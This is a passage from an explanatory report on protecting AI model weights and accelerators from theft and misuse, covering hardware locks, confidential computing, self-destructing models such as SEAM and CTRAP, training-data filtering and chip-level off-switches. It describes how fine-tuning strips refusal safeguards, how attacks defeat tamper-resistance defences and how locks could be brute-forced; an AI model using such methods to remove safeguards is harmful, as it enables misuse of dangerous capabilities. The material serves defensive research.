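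These numbers are invented, although 5 per cent is realistic for PUFs in chips. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found error rates of about 1 to 5 per cent. The designer needs a gap between the largest change that noise causes and the smallest that an intruder causes, just as a warhead designer needs one between the failure temperatures of the two links. Checking separately for broken tracks, as Immler and colleagues do, helps to widen the gap.

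The comparison fails completely once the device is on, because the key is then in working memory and cutting the cover no longer removes it. The device has to detect the intrusion and erase the key, as any battery-backed module does. The passive protection would work for an AI server in transit or in storage, but data centres run their accelerators day and night, so a thief inside the building would usually find the machine running.

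### Protecting weights while the model runs

*Confidential computing* tries to protect data in use. The processor encrypts a program's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the server's operator shouldn't be able to read the data. The processor can also send a signed report of the software it is running, and the owner of the weights can withhold the key until the report shows the expected software. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) lists Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators as supporting confidential computing. Nvidia's older A100 does not support it.

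In 2025, several research teams showed that people with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat confidential computing on current processors. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the protection to resist such physical attacks.

That is a fair answer for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears other customers or a hacked administrator's account. It doesn't help someone who fears that an attacker will get hold of the server itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about secure components generally. Manufacturers designed them against other threats, and using them to protect something as valuable as a frontier model would attract much stronger attackers.

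An enclosure around the whole accelerator would address physical access more directly, but the chip's heat makes that harder than wrapping a small card.

### Tying a model to one machine

Another approach is to make the weights work on only one machine, or one type of machine. A thief who copies the file would also have to copy or steal the hardware. In 2024, Clifford and colleagues studied two versions of this, which they call soft and hard locking.

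A soft lock makes the model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware. Different accelerators support different shortcuts, such as low-precision numbers or *pruning*, which removes some of the weights. The owner trains the model further so that it works normally in the approved form but badly in another. One image classifier locked this way sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93 per cent accuracy. Pruning a quarter of its weights cut its accuracy to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing.

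A thief can avoid the loss of accuracy by imitating the approved hardware in software. In tests, this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Clifford and colleagues also found that in some configurations an unauthorised user could recover most of the lost accuracy with modest effort. A soft lock is therefore more a nuisance to a thief than a barrier, but it adds no overhead for the owner once the model is running.

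A hard lock scrambles the stored weights with a key derived from a *fingerprint* of the machine. The machine measures its own fingerprint and unscrambles the weights as it loads them. A small image classifier kept its original accuracy of 95.4 per cent with the right fingerprint and scored 10 per cent with any other. Unscrambling happened only at loading and took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time.

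How well a hard lock resists guessing depends almost entirely on the fingerprint. One fingerprint comes from counting the clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions. The result is a 20-bit number, so it has at most about a million possible values, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for a 256-bit key.

| Key | Possible values | Processor time to try them all at 0.3 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
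| 20-bit clock fingerprint | about 1 million | 3.6 days |
| 256-bit key | about 10⁷⁷ | about 10⁶⁹ years |

A thousand processors would get through the first row in about five minutes. Clifford and colleagues propose a form of scrambling in which a wrong guess yields weights that look statistically normal, so an attacker has to run the model to check each guess. For a big model, this could greatly increase the computation needed per guess. But a 256-bit key has about 10⁷¹ times as many possible values as a 20-bit fingerprint, and no realistic amount of computation per guess makes up for that difference.

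The real number of clock fingerprints may be far below a million, because there are only so many GPU models. Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 gave the same fingerprint because they use the same chip. A buyer of either card would have the key to a model locked to the other.

Clifford and colleagues also consider a PUF in the GPU's own memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. This pattern can supply more than 256 bits and identify a single device. But some of the bits are predictable. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a nominal 10-bit PUF that offers only about 8 bits of real variety, or 256 identities instead of 1,024. Losing a fifth of the bits would be a problem for a 20-bit fingerprint but not for a long PUF.

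A PUF inside a chip does not protect the rest of the system. Immler and colleagues note that it generally can't reveal whether somebody tampered with other parts while the power was off. The PUF makes the key hard to reproduce elsewhere, but breaking in usually doesn't ruin the key, so it is less like a weak link than their cover, where breaking in does ruin the key.

Fingerprints can also lock out the owner. One of the three kinds changes with the software framework version as well as the GPU model. Clifford and colleagues say that driver updates, minor chip revisions and ageing hardware are problems for large deployments. They suggest tolerating small changes, which would again make the key less exact.

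All these locks are designed to stop an attacker who has the weights but not the authorised machine. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to that machine, and state that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security". They present the locks as a supplement to encryption and secure hardware, useful where a full key management system would be impractical. A machine-specific lock would give some protection if someone carelessly leaked the file, but a thief who takes the server gets both the file and the machine's fingerprint.

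Lyu and colleagues use a PUF for tracing instead. Each authorised device adds a faint pattern, derived from its own PUF, to the model's outputs. If someone trains a copy on those outputs, the copy inherits the pattern, and the owner can identify the device that produced them. Like a watermark hidden in the weights, the pattern is tamper evidence and does not prevent the theft.

### Locks inside the model's arithmetic

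With a hard lock, the machine restores the original weights in its memory, where a thief might read them. Some designers avoid this by leaving the weights permanently altered and having the accelerator compensate during the calculation.

In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues published an early version called the Hardware Protected Neural Network. It assigns bits of a secret key to some of the network's *neurons*, the small units that each add up weighted inputs. A neuron's bit determines whether its sum changes sign. The network is trained with these sign changes in place, so it gives correct answers only on hardware that applies the same ones. The key stays inside a trusted chip, and the scheme assumes an attacker can't read it there.

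This worked on the classifiers of the time, but a large language model has so many weights that it can tolerate a lot of disruption. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried it in *LLA* on four language models with about four to eight billion weights each. In most configurations, a wrong key reduced performance only slightly.

The logic-locked accelerator (LLA) puts the lock where a language model is more fragile. The model is a stack of similar blocks, and a few unusually large values inside them affect the output far more than the rest. LLA finds the neurons most responsible for these values in one early block and shuffles the order of their outputs.

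The mathematics is short. Let h be the list of values that the neurons produce and W the table of weights that multiplies it next, so an ordinary model calculates hW. Let K be a secret shuffle and Kᵀ the shuffle that reverses it. The owner replaces W in the file with KᵀW. The authorised accelerator applies K to the values just before the multiplication, and the two shuffles cancel:

(hK)(KᵀW) = hW.

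A chip with a different shuffle, K′, calculates hK′KᵀW. This multiplies the values by the wrong weights, and the errors spread through all the later blocks. Before shuffling, LLA also mixes the values so that they have roughly equal influence. When Li and colleagues left this step out, some wrong keys still produced a fairly good model.

The accelerator does the shuffling with a small network of switches, each controlled by one key bit. A group of 16 values needs 56 switches, so a key of 7,168 bits covers 128 groups, or 2,048 values. Using it adds less than 0.1 per cent to the computation. Wrong keys made all four models unusable in every configuration Li and colleagues tried.

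The length of a 7,168-bit shuffling key can't be compared with that of a 256-bit encryption key, because someone who puts most of the shuffled values back in order may get a model that partly works, while knowing most of an encryption key reveals nothing in the file. Li and colleagues tested attacks of this kind. The best restored up to 86 per cent of the positions when the lock covered 256 values, but none restored more than 38 per cent when it covered 8,192.

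These tests were fairly gentle. Li and colleagues stopped each attack after two hours and ran everything on a workstation with one GPU. A company or government that wanted the model could spend thousands of times as much. The experiments also ran the lock's arithmetic on an ordinary GPU, so they didn't test how well a physical chip would resist attack.

Li and colleagues assume a quite strong attacker, who has the whole altered file and some of the training data and can query a working copy of the model. But he can't read the key inside the accelerator or run an unauthorised model on it. They leave the protection of the key to existing methods such as PUFs and tamper-proof memory, so the lock can be no more secure than those methods. If the owner distributes one altered file to many customers, all their accelerators need the same shuffle, so a key taken from one chip would unlock every copy.

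Li and colleagues admit that an attacker with enough computing power may be able to replace the protected block, since the lock covers only that block and the file contains all the others in their usual form. The equivalent for a warhead would be a thief who can manufacture the one part that the tampering ruined. Encrypting every block leaves the attacker no working ones to build on.

| Method | What the owner alters | Result on the wrong machine or with the wrong key | Cost to an authorised user | What the attacker lacks |
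|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft lock (Clifford and colleagues) | Further training ties the weights to one format | Accuracy as low as guessing, or about half the speed | None when running | The approved hardware |
| Hard lock (Clifford and colleagues) | A fingerprint scrambles the stored weights | 10% accuracy instead of 95.4% | 0.3 to 2.7 seconds at loading, for a small model | The approved hardware |
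| Hardware Protected Neural Network | Training includes secret sign changes | Slight loss in most tests on language models | Training with the key from the start | The key in the chip |
| LLA (Li and colleagues) | A secret shuffle changes one block | Unusable in every test | Under 0.1% more computation | The key in the chip |

### Models built into silicon

A manufacturer can go further and build the weights into the chip. An ordinary accelerator reads weights from memory, so it can run different models. In 2026, Taalas, a Canadian start-up, announced a chip with a single model fixed in its circuits.

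A running copy of such a model is a physical object, so nobody can send it over a network, and a thief who wants ten copies has to take ten chips. Warhead designers took this protection for granted, but a file lacks it. It isn't a lock, however, because a stolen chip would work for the thief as it did for the owner unless the designer also included a check for an authorised user. If bypassing that check ruined the circuits that hold the weights, the chip would probably resemble a warhead with a PAL more closely than any of the methods above does.

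But the weights also exist outside the chip, in the design file the factory needs and in the developer's original file. Theft was hardly a concern for Taalas's first chip, because it runs Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already published. A developer with a secret model would have to trust the chip designer and the factory with its weights, which might create more opportunities for theft than the chip removes.

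The chip also has to resist inspection. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the microscopes engineers use to image chips are getting cheaper, although modern chips are becoming more complex and harder to examine. Reading billions of weights out of the silicon would be a large job, but it would only have to succeed once, because the resulting file could be copied.

### Copies from before the lock

A key can realistically meet Smith and Weingart's second requirement, that the secret was unknown outside the device to begin with, because a module can generate the key inside its own enclosure. Model weights, however, are trained across thousands of accelerators over several months, and many people and programs may have access to them before anyone applies a lock.

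Training with a key, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, does little in practice to avoid this problem, although the network is locked from the start. Anyone with both the weights and the key can write out an ordinary, unlocked model, because changing the sign of a neuron's sum has the same effect as changing the signs of the weights that go into it. The machines that train the network need both. LLA does not avoid the problem even in theory, because the owner applies it to a finished model.

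These methods can at most deny a thief access to a particular copy of the weights. None of them affects a *pre-lock copy*, a usable copy from before the weights were locked.

An owner can reduce the danger by encrypting each saved version as the training run produces it, with keys from a module, and by limiting who can reach the accelerators in the meantime. But the owner can't prove that no other copy exists.

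## Models trained to lose ability when modified

An owner who can't rule out stray copies might want every copy that leaves the company to carry its own protection. Some researchers have tried to put the weak link in the weights themselves, by training a model so that adapting it for harmful purposes also ruins its general ability. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) traces the idea to Peter Henderson and colleagues, who proposed self-destructing models in 2023. Henderson's group looked for weights from which further training works normally for acceptable tasks but gets stuck for harmful ones. According to Wang and colleagues, a more intensive attack could still succeed against those models.

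### Guarding a use, not a file

These methods defend against *fine-tuning*, which is training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Companies fine-tune their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can easily fine-tune it to comply again. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

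A self-destructing model guards against its use for harmful tasks that resemble the examples its developer trained it on. A thief can still run the stolen file for everything the model ordinarily does, such as writing software, so these methods do little for a company that wants to keep a secret model from a competitor. They suit a company that publishes its weights, or one that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload.

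### How SEAM ties harm to damage

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, relies on two quantities from ordinary training. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a set of example answers. The *gradient* is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Let gH be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and gB the gradient of the loss on benign ones. An attacker who takes a step of size e against gH changes the two losses by approximately

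harmful loss: −e(gH·gH)

benign loss: −e(gH·gB).

The product gH·gB is positive if the two gradients point roughly the same way and negative if they oppose each other. SEAM trains the model until they oppose each other, so a training step that improves the model at harmful tasks makes it worse at everything else.

If the gradients of the harmful and benign losses each have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.9, they point in nearly opposite directions. With a step size e of 0.1, a step that lowers the harmful loss by about 0.10 raises the benign loss by about 0.09. If the cosine were +0.3 instead, the same step would lower the benign loss by about 0.03, and the attacker would get a harmful model that was also slightly better at ordinary tasks.

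This arithmetic holds only near the starting point, because it treats the loss as a straight line. If the loss is curved, the change includes an extra term of roughly half the curvature times e². With a curvature of 2, that term is only 0.01 for a step of 0.1, but for a step of 1 it is as large as the change the slope predicts. A real attack also takes hundreds of steps, and both gradients change along the way. They may be opposed in the released file but not a hundred steps later, so only experiments can show whether the damage accumulates.

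The opposition is also incomplete unless the cosine is exactly −1. At −0.9, some directions still lower the harmful loss without raising the benign loss, but a step of 0.1 in the best of them lowers the harmful loss by only about 0.04. So in principle the trap makes harmful training slower and harder to steer but doesn't prevent it.

A rise of 0.09 in the benign loss is a long way from ruining a model. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second part to the training, which raises the harmful loss in advance. The attacker then needs more steps to bring it down, and each step does more damage. A third part trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its ordinary abilities stable. The full objective is

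L = L(unlearn) + αL(refuse) + βL(oppose),

where L(oppose) is the cosine between the two gradients, α is 1 and β is 0.01. When they left out L(oppose), attacks no longer reduced the model's ability. Without L(refuse), the model was close to guessing before anybody attacked it.

Minimising the cosine takes a lot of computation because it requires knowing how each gradient changes when any weight changes. For a model with seven billion weights, that is a table with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing this table by calculating the gradients twice, at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, and using the difference. They prove a limit on the resulting error. The limit shrinks as the shift gets smaller, but too small a shift causes rounding errors.

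### What happened when they attacked it

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model Meta published in 2023. Wang and colleagues trained it with 4,000 harmful questions and answers from a public collection called BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary ones. The training slightly lowered its average score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, and the model still learned new benign tasks about as well as before.

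They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 other harmful examples from BeaverTails, repeating the attack at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful questions. Ability is the average score on the four tests, where guessing would score roughly 25 per cent.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, unprotected | Ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
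|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The unprotected model became harmful and kept almost all of its ability. In the published sample from a gentler attack, the SEAM model still refused harmful requests in fluent English, so up to that point SEAM works more like a refusal that is hard to remove than like a weak link. At the two highest rates, the model collapsed and its answers became strings of commas and short words.

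Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent while its ability stays above 30 per cent. None of the results in the table meets that test, but three others in the paper do. Attacks left Llama 3.2 3B with a harmfulness of 17.5 per cent and an ability of 40.4, and Llama 3.1 8B with 12.6 and 35.5. Llama 2 scored 11.7 and 49.7 after SEAM training on half of the BeaverTails categories and an attack with the other half. All three are far less harmful than unprotected models after the same attacks. But several more results have a harmfulness between 9 and 10 per cent, so the claim that every attack fails depends a good deal on the threshold.

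They also tried attacks designed with SEAM in mind, including one that tried to preserve the model's general ability. Harmfulness stayed below 10 per cent in the attacks that used harmful fine-tuning. They leave for later work the important questions of whether an attack aimed at one specific harmful task could succeed and whether SEAM works on very large models. The largest model they tested has eight billion weights. Before any attack, the protection lowered its score from 61.5 to 55.2 per cent, a larger drop than Llama 2's.

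### Other ways to make tampering backfire

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly train a model to collapse when modified. They argue that making a model forget harmful material isn't enough, because a capable model quickly relearns it. When they tested two methods of forgetting, the protected models became nearly as harmful as an unprotected one after about 400 steps of fine-tuning.

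CTRAP (for "collapse trap") rehearses the attack during training. At each stage it calculates where the weights would be after one harmful step, then measures how close a model with those weights would be to producing a single fixed word, such as "error", in reply to everything. Training minimises

ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λℓ(collapse)(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data)).

Here θ is the weights, and the expression in the last bracket is the weights after the imagined step. The first term keeps the current model safe and useful, and the second makes it collapse if its weights move a step in the harmful direction. SEAM makes an attacker's training reduce the model's general performance, whereas CTRAP makes that training lead to a particular collapsed state.

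The size of the imagined step, α, matters a great deal. In one comparison on a small attack, the harmfulness score was 2.2 per cent when α was 0.1 but between 8 and 13 per cent for the larger and smaller values tested. The starting-point problem recurs here, because a trap built for one step has to work against an attacker who takes many steps of a size he chooses. Yi and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that a company keeps the weights and does the fine-tuning, while the attacker can only upload data.

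*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, self-degraded defence. It fine-tunes the model to answer harmful questions with well-written replies about something else, so a question about bullying a child might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. An attacker who then trains the model to give harmful answers must make these replies less likely. Chen and colleagues expect this to reduce the model's general ability too, because the replies are like the good answers it gives to ordinary questions. They support this with a proof, but only for a much simplified model of how a neural network uses its features.

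Both groups report large reductions in harmful answers:

| Method and model | Harmful examples in the attack | Harmful answers, unprotected | Harmful answers, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP, Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| CTRAP, Llama 2 7B | average of attacks with 100 to 500 | 34.2% | 10.4% |
| CTRAP, Qwen2 7B | average of attacks with 100 to 500 | 22.4% | 1.5% |
| SDD, Llama 2 7B | 100 | 43.3% | 18.1% |
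| SDD, Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 | 80.0% | 0% |

The two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Yi and colleagues count every answer that a moderation model flags, while Chen and colleagues count only answers with the highest possible harm score. As Chen and colleagues point out, 0 per cent on their measure doesn't mean there were no harmful answers.

After malicious fine-tuning, the SDD version of Llama 2 Chat fell from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25. After benign fine-tuning it scored 49.1. The comparison has no figure for an unprotected model after the same malicious fine-tuning, so it doesn't prove that SDD caused the drop. SDD probably did, because the unprotected Llama 2 lost little ability in Wang and colleagues' experiments. CTRAP's main comparisons cover harmfulness after an attack and accuracy after benign fine-tuning, but not how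 much general ability an attacked model keeps. After benign fine-tuning, accuracy on three tasks was on average within about a percentage point of an ordinary model's.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, also simulates attacks during training, but its goal is for the model to keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe it in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, checks whether the altered model still favors refusals over harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights so that it does. A separate term keeps the model's answers and internal activity on benign text close to what they were. A successful TAR model would still work after an attack, so TAR is a form of tamper resistance and has no equivalent of a weak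 link.

### Tests by other researchers

Kuo and colleagues also trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them against harmful fine-tuning. After the attack, the unprotected model gave harmful answers 76.6 per cent of the time, the TAR version 50.4 per cent and the SEAM version 73.4 per cent. SEAM barely helped in this test. A collapsed model would be unlikely to give so many harmful answers, so the fine-tuning apparently did not trigger the collapse that SEAM is designed to cause.

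This is much worse than Wang and colleagues' own results for the same base model, possibly because the training data differed. In their main experiments, Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on conversations published by Anthropic, while Wang and colleagues trained it on BeaverTails, from which they also drew their attack data. Even if that explains the gap, it is a weakness of the method, because a developer who publishes weights can't choose an attacker's data.

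TAR resisted better but lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.0 per cent to 47.4, compared with 63.0 for SEAM. Chen and colleagues used TAR as a comparison on Llama 2 Chat and found that between 33 and 60 per cent of the model's answers got the highest harm score after fine-tuning on 10 to 100 harmful examples. Both results come from other people's versions of TAR, and a method this delicate may do better when its inventors apply it.

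In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that they had drawn harmful answers from models protected with SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning, with success rates between 16 and 96 per cent. Wang and colleagues had themselves found that one attack that needs no harmful fine-tuning succeeded 98 per cent of the time against SEAM and 99 per cent against the unprotected model. Further training with more varied refusals cut the rate against SEAM to 36 per cent. Kuo and colleagues also propose an extra training stage. Adding it to TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning attacks to 43 per cent, but one of the other attacks still worked 67 per cent of the time.

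These results are more damaging than a high score against one version of SEAM, because they concern the basic design. SEAM makes a model lose ability only when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The harmful knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who finds another way to extract it can avoid the defense.

### Which copy gets damaged

Within a single copy, the protection works much like a warhead's weak link. It is passive, since the attacker's own training does the damage and no sensor has to recognise an attacker. The damage also seems to last. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed Llama 2 with 10,000 examples, using about 50 times as much computation as the attack. Its score rose from 24.5 to at most 25.8 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent originally.

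An attacker has no reason to attempt this repair, because SEAM ruins only one session of work and he can reload the intact original file from his disk.

Lost work could still discourage an attacker with little money or skill. Repeating the same attack probably won't help, so he would need to find a different one. Wang and colleagues ran each of their main attacks 20 times from different random starting points, and SEAM's harmfulness scores typically varied by about a percentage point.

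Self-destructing models also differ from locked weapons in that the authorised user and the attacker hold the same file, and neither has anything like a PAL code. The protection responds to certain kinds of training, whoever does it, so a safety researcher who wants to measure how dangerous a tampered model could become would trigger it just as a criminal would. These models therefore fall outside the definition of a lock used here.

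False alarms seem less of a problem for these models than for a warhead. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, its ability rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent. An owner who triggered the collapse by accident could reload the file, as an attacker can.

The developer usually also has a copy of the model from before the protective training. Destroying that copy would prevent the developer from starting again with a better method, which seems a serious loss while the existing methods are this unreliable.

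CTRAP's setting is more favourable to the defender. If a company keeps the weights and fine-tunes them on request, a customer whose model collapses has no copy to reload. He has to submit another job, which the company can charge for, examine or refuse. A failed attempt sets the attacker back mainly because the company never gave him the weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the backup problem if the original file never contained the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter first searched for listed terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed part of the flagged material. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of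 the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, outperforming the best existing post-training methods by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

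This resistance comes from the model's lack of dangerous knowledge, not from a lock. Reloading the file doesn't help an attacker, because the file lacks the ability too, so he has to supply the missing knowledge himself. There is also no earlier, more dangerous copy to steal, unless the developer also trained an unfiltered model, as O'Brien and colleagues did for comparison.

The attack used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the text in the original training, and took 17 hours on two H200 accelerators. Someone with more text and more time might get further. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and could answer questions about a passage they had just been given. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model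 and gave it the information in the prompt.

Filtering probably suits specialised facts better than general skills. A developer can remove papers on a narrow topic in biology, but a model that can't write persuasively or find bugs in software would be much less useful. The developer also has to decide before training what to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding deliberately false documents on the topic, but the filtered models often scored higher on the test questions as a result, perhaps because the documents taught them the vocabulary.

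Filtering also keeps the knowledge from authorised users, including biologists with a good reason to want it. For models that stay on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. Ordinary access controls could then protect the database, and the company could change or withdraw access without altering the weights.

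## Accelerators that stop working without permission or after tampering

An accelerator resembles a warhead much more closely than a weights file does. Its computing power sits in one object, and a designer can put a lock on every route to that power. Each failed attempt to get past the locks can ruin a chip, because damage inside it is very hard to repair. An attacker can't restore a ruined chip from a backup, and few companies run the very advanced factories needed to make another, so the attacker has to buy or steal a replacement.

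A stolen accelerator is less dangerous on its own than a stolen warhead, because it only does arithmetic quickly and any similar chip without a lock can do the same. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips, so a lock on accelerators is most useful against someone who needs many of them at once, such as a smuggler supplying a large data centre or a state that has promised not to train models above a certain size. It does less to stop a thief who wants to run stolen weights on two servers.

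### A processor that guards the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, presents the most detailed proposal, known as flexHEGs. The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. The secure enclosure seals the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor inside a package that detects intrusion.

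The guarantee processor can certify what its chip has done by signing statements with a private key. For example, each processor could count the operations its chip contributed to a model and send the count on with the results. The last processor could then certify that training stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about the model. The processor can also block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

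A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers where to put this processor. If it only monitors the accelerator from the side, a determined owner may be able to feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne prefer an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data can enter or leave the accelerator. An interlock doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's reports of its own activity, and it can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. By their rough estimate, encrypting the fast link between Nvidia H100 accelerators would take about 3 per cent of each chip's computing power, while encrypting the traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

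The enclosure works much like the one around an IBM security module, but it must also let out the 1,200 watts of heat that an accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 produces. If the enclosure's wall runs between the chip and its cooler, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside too, the wall must let the heat out. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air pass but blocks any straight line of sight, with radio sensors to detect a change in its shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to another loop at the wall.

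When the enclosure detects an intruder, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It can also ruin the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues make this step optional because not every use of a flexHEG needs it.

### Why promises about the future need disablement

Suppose a state has agreed to a limit on training and lets inspectors visit its data centres. To cheat secretly, it must tamper with many chips without leaving a trace on any that the inspectors might examine. If 1,000 of its 100,000 chips have been altered, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A seal that reliably shows tampering is enough here, because the state mainly fears detection. The seal also lets inspectors trust the untouched chips' records of their past work.

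A state that breaks the agreement openly doesn't mind leaving traces, so it can cut into the enclosures in front of the inspectors. Wiping the signing key prevents the chips from producing trustworthy signed statements, but they can still train a model. A guarantee about their future use would therefore last only as long as the owner wanted it to. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such a guarantee needs a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor.

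Disabling a chip has to damage its hardware, because erasing information may not be enough. A chip needs *firmware*, the basic program that makes its parts work, so a designer could encrypt the firmware with a key that the enclosure destroys on intrusion. But every chip of that type runs the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would need to obtain an unencrypted copy only once to unlock all his chips, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it, so the backup problem applies here too. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift version that wipes the program a chip needs to start up, but it probably has the same weakness.

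Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to damage the chip itself:

- Capacitors outside the chip could send it more voltage than its circuits can survive. This needs no change to the chip's design, so it suits existing accelerators.
- Thousands or millions of *antifuses* could sit throughout the chip. An antifuse is a tiny gap that a high voltage turns permanently into a connection, and the chip would work only if the right ones were still open. Designers would have to include them from the start.
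- A reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out critical parts. They call this option more experimental.

Like the permanent failure of a weak link, spreading the damage is meant to keep an attacker from restoring the device. An attacker who knows that tampering always breaks one particular circuit can plan to repair or replace it. Repairing a million antifuses scattered among billions of transistors would be much harder.

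### An off-switch in thousands of places

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes a design that, unlike an enclosure, doesn't have to detect an intruder. It puts thousands of small, independent *security blocks* throughout the accelerator. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering a packet of data left or right, but only if the block has recently received permission.

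The permission works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's *usage allowance* is zero, so it does no work.
2. The block generates a *nonce*, a random number meant for a single use, and sends it to whoever authorises the chip.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a *licence* that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, raises its allowance by a set amount.
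5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

A block that worked a billion times a second would need an allowance of about 86 trillion uses to run for a day. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops unless it has a new licence. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch. He chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

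The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 bits, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Even if there were a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The manufacturer wires a public key into the circuit, which the block uses to check the authoriser's signatures. Creating a signature requires the matching private key, which stays elsewhere, so the block holds no secret that an attacker could extract.

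The allowance resets to zero when the power goes off, so a chip that a thief unplugs and carries away won't run. But an owner may be able to save up permission, because the allowance counts operations rather than days, and a chip left idle but powered on keeps what it has. Petrie and Aarne noticed this problem with licences that count a chip's cycles, and they suggest requiring reports on how much the owner has used the chip.

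Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

### The odds against cutting out every block

Each block performs only trivial operations, which an engineer could easily work out, so a skilled attacker with equipment that can alter a finished chip might be able to stop one block from interfering. Petrie's design relies on making the attacker do this thousands of times. The transistors that check the licence sit right next to the ones that do the useful work, and both are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve, so every alteration risks damaging the chip.

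Petrie gives no success rate for such alterations. Suppose that each one succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins the chip. If the attacker has to alter all 10,000 blocks, his chance of ending up with a working chip is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

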